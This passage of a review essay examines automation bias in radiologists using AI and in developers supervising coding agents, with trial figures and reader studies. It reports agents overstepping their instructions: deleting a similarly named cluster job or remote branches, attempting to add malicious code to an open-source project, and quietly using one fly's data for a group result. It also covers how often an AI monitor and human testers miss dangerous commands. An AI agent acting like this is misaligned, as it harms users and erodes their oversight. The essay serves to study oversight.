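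Both kinds of study measure sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers find, and specificity, the share of healthy people they clear. Screening trials also report the recall rate, the share of people called back for more tests. The best trials count interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round is due.

### Following wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

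| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures compare mammograms that came with right suggestions to mammograms that came with wrong ones, not readings with and without AI. Right suggestions probably raised accuracy, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong ones. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the results don't carry over directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

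The artificial set-up helps to rule out the explanation that readers missed wrong suggestions because they were rare. Three in ten suggestions were wrong, yet even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The readers also lacked strong grounds for trust, since ten correct suggestions in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%.

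Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

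When the AI misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts the overseer to look again, whereas a false mark gives them something to examine.

### Missing what the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately picked many cases the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it marked as suspicious.

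On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Lack of skill can't explain this drop, because the same readers had found many of these cancers six weeks earlier. The rarity of AI errors doesn't explain it well either, since the AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases.

But when the AI wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, the readers became better at clearing her, so they were not simply deferring to it. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one example in which the AI put three marks on a normal mammogram. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without AI, but only two did with it. The marks' scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 may have reassured the readers.

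Readers therefore recalled fewer women, both with and without cancer. Part of the effect could come from a general reluctance to recall anyone in the second round. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the cases again. But if reluctance were the whole explanation, readers should also have missed more of the cancers that the AI marked correctly.

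### What the eyes were doing

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eye movements. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane writes that this explains the mechanism behind the fall in sensitivity, because the visual search itself contracted. The change seems too small to explain a fall of almost half, since it amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading.

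(Pesapane also writes that readers dwelled for less time on the cancers. Taib and colleagues' abstract reports shorter fixations, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, for the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie assigns the same figures to the missed cancers.)

The readers may have looked at the right places and dismissed what they saw. Similarly, the people who inspected circuit boards after the robot uncovered 90% of each board and still overlooked defects.

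A larger eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, found that AI made readers more accurate overall. Twelve breast radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The chance that a reader would rate a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case rose from about 93% to 97% with AI. With AI, readers looked at the lesions for a second longer, but their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Reading time hardly changed.

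Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it is for cancers that the AI marks. The same habit could be dangerous when the cancer is somewhere the AI didn't mark. Whether AI appears to help or harm in a reader study therefore depends heavily on how many of the AI's mistakes the researchers include.

### Who gains and who loses

Giving AI only to the radiologists who benefit from it requires a way to identify them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI. On a 100-point scale, the effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools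 did not predict who would benefit.

The weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more, either. They appear to gain more when researchers measure skill and improvement on the same cases, because a radiologist who misjudged a case by chance will probably do better on it the second time, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship between skill and improvement was no longer statistically significant.

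*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a smaller study in Singapore, suggests that experience matters more in reading mammograms. AI raised the sensitivity of junior residents from 57% to 62% and of senior residents from 55% to 64%. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 69% to 71%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI's accuracy was a better predictor in Yu and colleagues' data. When its estimate was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by 17 points, but such cases were very rare.

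### Too little weight on the AI

These results seem to show that radiologists trust AI too much, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), for which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. This study is not independent of the previous one, because the two share several authors and apparently the same 324 patient cases.

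The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds on own evidence).

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they don't. The weight of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the reader underweights the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They found this in the radiologists they studied, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes similar neglect in its experiment.

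Their second finding was that radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if pneumonia is present as if it is absent. If the two were independent, the odds should rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5, *d* = 1) will arrive at 8 to 1, or 89%. But if both judgments rest mostly on the same shadow, the AI's prediction might justify multiplying the odds by only 1.5. The correct odds are then 6 to 1, or 86%, so the radiologist is overconfident despite underweighting the AI.

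Underweighting alone cannot make AI harmful in this model, but double-counting can. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless training can correct these errors.

This is consistent with the reader studies on wrong advice, because radiologists can give the AI too little weight on average and still accept its worst errors. They also have trouble telling which predictions to give more weight.

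AI that writes text could make this harder. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study in which readers worked with language models that gave reasons for their suggestions. Better reasons made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. Expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions. A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report faces the same difficulty, since a well-written draft can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

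### The Swedish trial

Results from live screening are much more encouraging. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Radiologists therefore still read every mammogram, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that their reading workload fell by 44%.

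The table combines the detection rates from that position paper with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
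| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI would raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This range rules out a rise of more than 20%, but the observed fall could be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together totaled about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers in the AI group would probably otherwise have been found later or never. Finding a cancer earlier may help the patient, but only some of these cancers would have appeared before the next screening.

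None of these outcomes separately measures how carefully the radiologists read. If the single readers of low-scoring mammograms had become careless, the AI could still have found enough extra cancers elsewhere to hide it. In the Norwegian data used in *Performance across different versions*, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave scores below 10 to about 13% of the cancers found at screening. Under the MASAI rule, one radiologist would read those mammograms instead of two.

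That reader's mammograms also contain fewer cancers than before. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting by AI may change how readily radiologists call a mammogram suspicious, without their noticing. A reader might therefore miss a larger share of the cancers without feeling any less responsible.

### The German study

PRAIM, a study in Germany's screening programme, shows more clearly what the radiologists did. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. If either found something suspicious, a conference of at least three decided whether to recall her.

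The AI system tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it as highly suspicious, a safety-net alert showed where to look, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The study was not randomised, and radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it mainly for examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the estimated gain depends on the adjustment for this habit. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways and got similar results.

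The safety net produced much of the benefit. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of those in the AI group. The second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, so they were not just following the AI. Some of those rejections may have been missed cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate in a follow-up.

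Radiologists see the "normal" tag before they form their own opinion, so it has more potential to make them careless than the safety net, which shows them the AI's opinion afterwards. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no AI verdict. But the tagged examinations were presumably easier, and Eisemann and colleagues could not time the control group.

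What the radiologists found in these examinations is more informative. The AI analysed every examination in the study, including those in the control group, so it is possible to compare the two groups:

| Examinations that the AI tagged as normal | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
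| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists found cancer a little more than half as often in tagged examinations when at least one of them used the AI viewer. This would be expected if the tag made them less vigilant. But with only 45 cancers, the difference is near the limit of what chance could produce. The radiologists also sent just as many of these examinations to a conference, which suggests they weren't clearing them without scrutiny. And they may have switched to the other viewer when a tagged examination looked odd, which would have moved cancers into the control group.

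Even if the tag did make radiologists less careful, reading tagged examinations less carefully might have been a sensible use of their time. Radiologists in the AI group found about one cancer for every 7,700 tagged examinations. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, two readers would need almost 170 hours between them to find one. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

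### How a better system can have a less vigilant reader

Taib and colleagues report a drop in sensitivity from 71% to 39%, but only for cancers that the AI missed. Screening trials in which AI helps to find more cancers cover all cancers. This difference in cases explains much of the apparent conflict between the results, and more simply than Pesapane's argument that the human beside the algorithm reconciles such findings.

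Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 90 of the cancers. Readers find 80% of those 90 without AI and 90% with it. These figures are invented, but the rates used for the ten cancers the AI misses are roughly those in Taib and colleagues' study.

| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that the AI marks | 72 | 81 |
| 10 that the AI misses | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 79 | 85 |

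The system finds six more cancers, but the readers catch 40% of the cancers the AI misses rather than 70%. A trial would show the rise from 79 to 85 cancers found, but could not show the fall from seven to four among those the AI missed. If the AI missed more than about 24% of cancers, the same readers would do worse with it than without it. Taib and colleagues chose the cases in their test set so that the AI missed 35%.

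So a screening programme can be right to adopt AI even if its radiologists become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The loss of vigilance still matters, because it reduces the benefit and puts patients at risk if the AI gets worse. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist, who warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook changes after a software update. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases.

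Another option is to withhold the AI's opinion until the radiologists have given their own. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could still send the case to a conference. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional double reading. Radiologists can't defer to an opinion they haven't seen, although they may still read less carefully if they know the AI will read after them.

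### Agreement over several years

Most of these studies cover radiologists who were new to the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in one American hospital system who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, and tracked how often they disagreed with it across more than 100,000 scans.

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations.

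Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2–3% of the cases where the AI found none, and that rate stayed about the same throughout. This is slight evidence against a general loss of vigilance, because the rate should have fallen if they had stopped looking for clots the AI missed. Some of these diagnoses may have been false alarms, so the steady rate doesn't prove that the radiologists were catching as many real clots.

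The records also show that a radiologist's rate of agreement with the AI is a poor measure of effort. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often each radiologist hovered the mouse over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts and those who hovered over about 45% both agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time, while those in between agreed 91% of the time. A hospital that judged its radiologists by how often they overruled the AI would give the same rating to those who examined the alerts closely and those who mostly ignored them.

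### Did the radiologists feel less responsible?

None of these reader studies or trials reports how responsible the radiologists felt or how much they feared being sued. Studies that measure either of these alongside the errors radiologists catch are hard to find, if they exist. Dratsch nonetheless told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. Gommers made a similar recommendation in an RSNA press release, but neither of their studies tested whether accountability has this effect.

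Reader studies are also a poor place to observe a loss of responsibility, because participants have little responsibility to begin with. Agarwal and colleagues told their participants that the cases were old, so a mistake could not hurt a patient or lead to a lawsuit, with or without AI. Radiologists might be more careful in a clinic, where both can happen, or less careful because they are tired and have a full queue.

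Of the explanations in the first section, rare errors and a lack of skill can't account for much of the drop that Taib and colleagues observed. Misplaced trust could, since their readers had little experience with AI and may have assumed that it would mark any cancer worth finding. A reader who felt less responsible because the AI had also looked would behave the same way.

A survey of Swedish breast radiologists, *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, included questions about responsibility but did not measure performance. Of 47 respondents, 31 considered the radiologist highly or fairly highly responsible for assessments made with AI support, and ten were uncertain. Only six considered the radiologist that responsible if the AI read alone, perhaps with the radiologist overseeing it. In that case, more respondents held the healthcare provider and the AI's developers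 responsible. Eighteen considered the AI responsible when it assisted a radiologist, and 23 when it read alone.

These answers show who radiologists think should be responsible for an AI's reading, which may differ from how responsible they feel when they sign a report. Other research comes closer to real consequences. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) varied whether the AI's findings would stay on file. In work described by Penn State, researchers asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist in a malpractice case.

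## Records and field studies of people supervising AI agents

A developer who gets a permission prompt from an AI agent often sees only a line of code and has to work out what will happen if it runs, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram can see what they have to judge.

### What a permission prompt leaves out

Prompts from coding agents usually show the command the agent wants to run, but not what the command will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever setup.py contains, and the prompt doesn't show those contents. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of the paper's 290 problem reports. In 80, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the command. Some involved both.

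A command can also be readable and still be wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. When one user asked the agent to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the most similar name on a computer cluster and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to somebody else. Another user asked it to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on a remote server when the user may have meant only the local ones.

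To judge either command, the user would have to know what it would affect, who else relied on that, whether anyone could undo the damage, and whether the original request covered the command. A conscientious developer could look all this up, but doing so for each of fifty prompts would use up much of the time the agent saves. One developer complained to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

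### Approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. Approval fatigue is the usual term for when people face so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Like the radiologists' rates of agreement with their AI, the approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people check. If 3% of the agent's proposed actions should be refused, a perfect overseer would also approve 97%.

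The 97% also excludes actions that users have chosen to allow without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% have rules with nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Some of these users may have good reasons, such as working in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can do little harm.

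Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study of how many dangerous actions people would catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones.

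The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode stopped 800 that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught few of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, which is where a second reviewer is most useful. They blocked about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

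Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but justified trust could explain it equally well, since the earlier prompts had been harmless. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

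### Testers with nothing to lose

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in interrupting users less. It reports that team and enterprise users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for merging, and it made auto mode the default on several plans a week after publishing these results. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is unlikely to come from favourable presentation alone, but the set-up matters a great deal.

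The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. Under the checking rule, they had little reason to read the prompts carefully, because they expected to bear almost none of the loss from a mistake. The same people might be far more careful with their employer's database. Anthropic did not measure how responsible the testers felt, so the experiment can't show that diluted responsibility caused the misses.

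The comparison also reveals little about false alarms, since a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Employees had refused some of these 52 actions, so people doing their own work do catch some of them. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

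People with no real stake can also do much better than the testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

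Several differences could explain why the participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third were for unwanted actions. The participants had also just answered questions about which actions they would want an agent to take. Some of what they let through may not have been a mistake, since 30 of the 34 were happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

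Yan also tested whether people block more unwanted actions when an automatic filter leaves them fewer prompts to review, as they should if the number of prompts is the main problem. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no improvement over people who reviewed all eighteen prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a full working day.

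### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

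Unlike the tester experiment, this evidence comes from people working on their own projects. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If these systems flagged many auto mode sessions in which the check had already stopped the dangerous action, those harmless sessions would have added to the total and lowered auto mode's percentage. Session length could bias the comparison the other way, because auto mode lets the agent work for longer, giving it more chances to do damage.

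Neither percentage is the chance that an ordinary session goes wrong. The figures also don't show whether the users who approved harmful actions had read the prompts. Those users may have read them and found nothing wrong, as the user with the similarly named job might have done.

### Why people question plans more than commands

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it acts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The agent and the users' formal responsibility are the same in both cases. If a capable agent simply made people feel that the result was no longer theirs, they would presumably approve plans just as readily.

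However, a user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily caught an error. They might prefer another approach, or reading the plan might have reminded them of something they forgot to ask for. Plans may also need correction more often than commands do.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) offer some reasons why people spend their effort on plans. They interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers said that changing a design early was easier than changing code later. They also wanted to choose which of several workable solutions the agent would use. One explained that an agent left to itself makes a technical decision in one part of a project, forgets it, and makes a different one hours later.

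The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. This was partly because they had already split the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. Stepping in partway also did little good. One developer found that new instructions didn't get an agent back on track once it had gone wrong, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

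All of this is consistent with the checking rule. Reading a plan once can prevent hours of wasted work, while commands have to be read one at a time, and reading one usually prevents nothing. A plan also describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, which a command often doesn't.

Several of the developers treated a good plan as evidence that the work was good, which is risky because the agent may not follow the plan. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." That developer may feel entirely responsible for the result without knowing how the agent reached it.

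### Stakes, deadlines and ownership

Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted their interviews in the summer of 2025, when agents were less capable. A year later, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

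People probably overestimate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. Only 14% of Anthropic's testers blocked a clearly dangerous command. The two groups were different people in different circumstances, but the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar gap between how confident people were and what they caught.

People said they were more careful when the stakes were higher. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and more than half said they would never give an agent full administrative control. Some interviewees considered whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a participant said the tasks "felt low stakes"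 and so didn't need as much effort.

Deadlines could override these habits. A developer with three hours to deliver something told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." The developer would test the result and ship it if it worked. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 students and working professionals, one of whom also described becoming "more mindless" when rushing and accepting lower quality to get the job done.

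The effect of ownership is hard to separate from the effect of stakes. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues in meetings would rely on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. Another built prototypes for demonstrations, didn't much care about their design, and was happy to let the agent "run wild". Only the first developer expected to have to explain the code, but mistakes in that code would also have done more damage.

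About 31% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. This fits poorly with a simple version of blame dilution, in which people would be less careful at work because their employer carries most of the loss and colleagues share the responsibility. These respondents may take more care at work because their mistakes there affect more people, or because a manager might ask them to account for an approval.

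One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees came closer to describing diluted responsibility, worrying that "letting something else act on our behalf" could be bad for people's responsibility for their own actions. This was a general worry, and the interviewee did not report checking less because they felt less responsible. Others described a lack of time or knowledge. One participant in the experiment knew what the code should produce but did not fully understand how it worked, so they accepted it and ran the tests. Another accepted the agent's code because writing it without help would have taken too long.

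Human review can also stop an agent from doing harm. During a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer refused malicious code that an agent had tried to add to an open-source project, according to a statement from the institute quoted by the legal news service Out-Law.

### Checks that look in the wrong place

People checking agents' work miss some errors even when they are trying hard to find them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. A team of biologists and computer scientists there gives ordinary laboratory tasks to agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The team examines how the agents did the tasks by reviewing their results and records afterwards, rather than watching them live.

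In one task, the agent had to compare fruit flies' walking speed with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's data and then averaged across the group. Its result, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong," fell within the range the team had set as correct, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. When the team looked at the steps, they found that the agent had used data from one fly, whose speed happened to be close to the group's average, to stand in for all the others.

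Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The researcher's quick test for this kind of analysis was to plot the left and right front legs and see whether they moved alternately, as a walking fly's legs do. But some errors would pass this test. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes, and the plot will still look plausible.

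Finding the agents' mistakes was the point of the team's project, so diluted responsibility can't explain why these errors are easy to miss. They were hard to spot because the output gave no sign of them and reading the full record is slow. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

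The coding experiment shows how often this sort of thing happens to ordinary users. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in 71 attempts at tasks where the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic tests:

| What participants did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked for a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
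| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways. They relied on the required tests alone in only six attempts. Far more often, they ran checks that couldn't have exposed the error, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

One task used a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge was sensible but wouldn't have revealed the problem. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five attempts, participants saw output that revealed an error but didn't recognise what it meant.

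Participants made extra checks in about 92% of attempts both before and after they saw how their first three solutions had fared, but the share of attempts in which they recognised the error rose from 31% to 54%. They seem to have looked in better places after seeing those results. If they had stopped caring about the result in the first round, they would probably have skipped the extra checks. They also took longer on tasks where they fixed the error (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though part of that time must have gone on the repair itself.

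Passi and Singh conclude that the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them should share responsibility for oversight with the user. Sharing responsibility could by itself make blame dilution worse, because it adds parties who might be expected to catch a mistake. Passi and Singh partly guard against this by asking organisations to specify who can stop an agent, demand a rerun or challenge a result, and to give those people the time and authority to do so.

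### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that the way companies design agents wears down the people who oversee them. The paper reviews earlier research and presents no new data. Passi also worked on the developer interviews and the laboratory study, so the three works are not independent.

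Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, someone who runs an agent wants the task finished but must also be ready to stop the agent. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for approval, so the user falls back on quick judgments. The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's skills fresh. The user gradually loses both the habit of looking closely and the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake.

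Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would make the next user's job even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. But Salerno and colleagues' interviews support one part of it. People said they sometimes approved requests out of haste or habit, and those approvals would be misleading as training feedback.

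Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a multi-step plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but a person still has to read them critically, and they think that ability is at risk. To the objection that better-trained agents won't need overseers, they respond that training on people's preferences could reward the qualities that make people less sceptical.

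The evidence from people who supervise agents is mixed. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals fell over a session, which fits the argument if it wasn't just a difference between fast and slow clickers. But that result covers a few hours at most and gives no evidence about lost skill. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had grown less careful, yet one of their interviewees had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. In the coding experiment, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden errors. With 36 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and people who use agents often may already have been better programmers. A fairer test would follow the same developers for a year or more and regularly measure how many planted errors they catch.

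If Mitchell and colleagues are right, holding overseers more accountable will help less the longer they have relied on agents. A developer who no longer understands the billing code can approve an edit that causes a wrong bill, even if they fear being blamed for it.

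## Accident reports, verdicts and vignette experiments on who gets blamed

Even if an AI agent makes its overseer feel less responsible, customers, employers and courts may still blame the overseer just as much. In that case, overseers worry less about consequences they still face.

### The moral crumple zone

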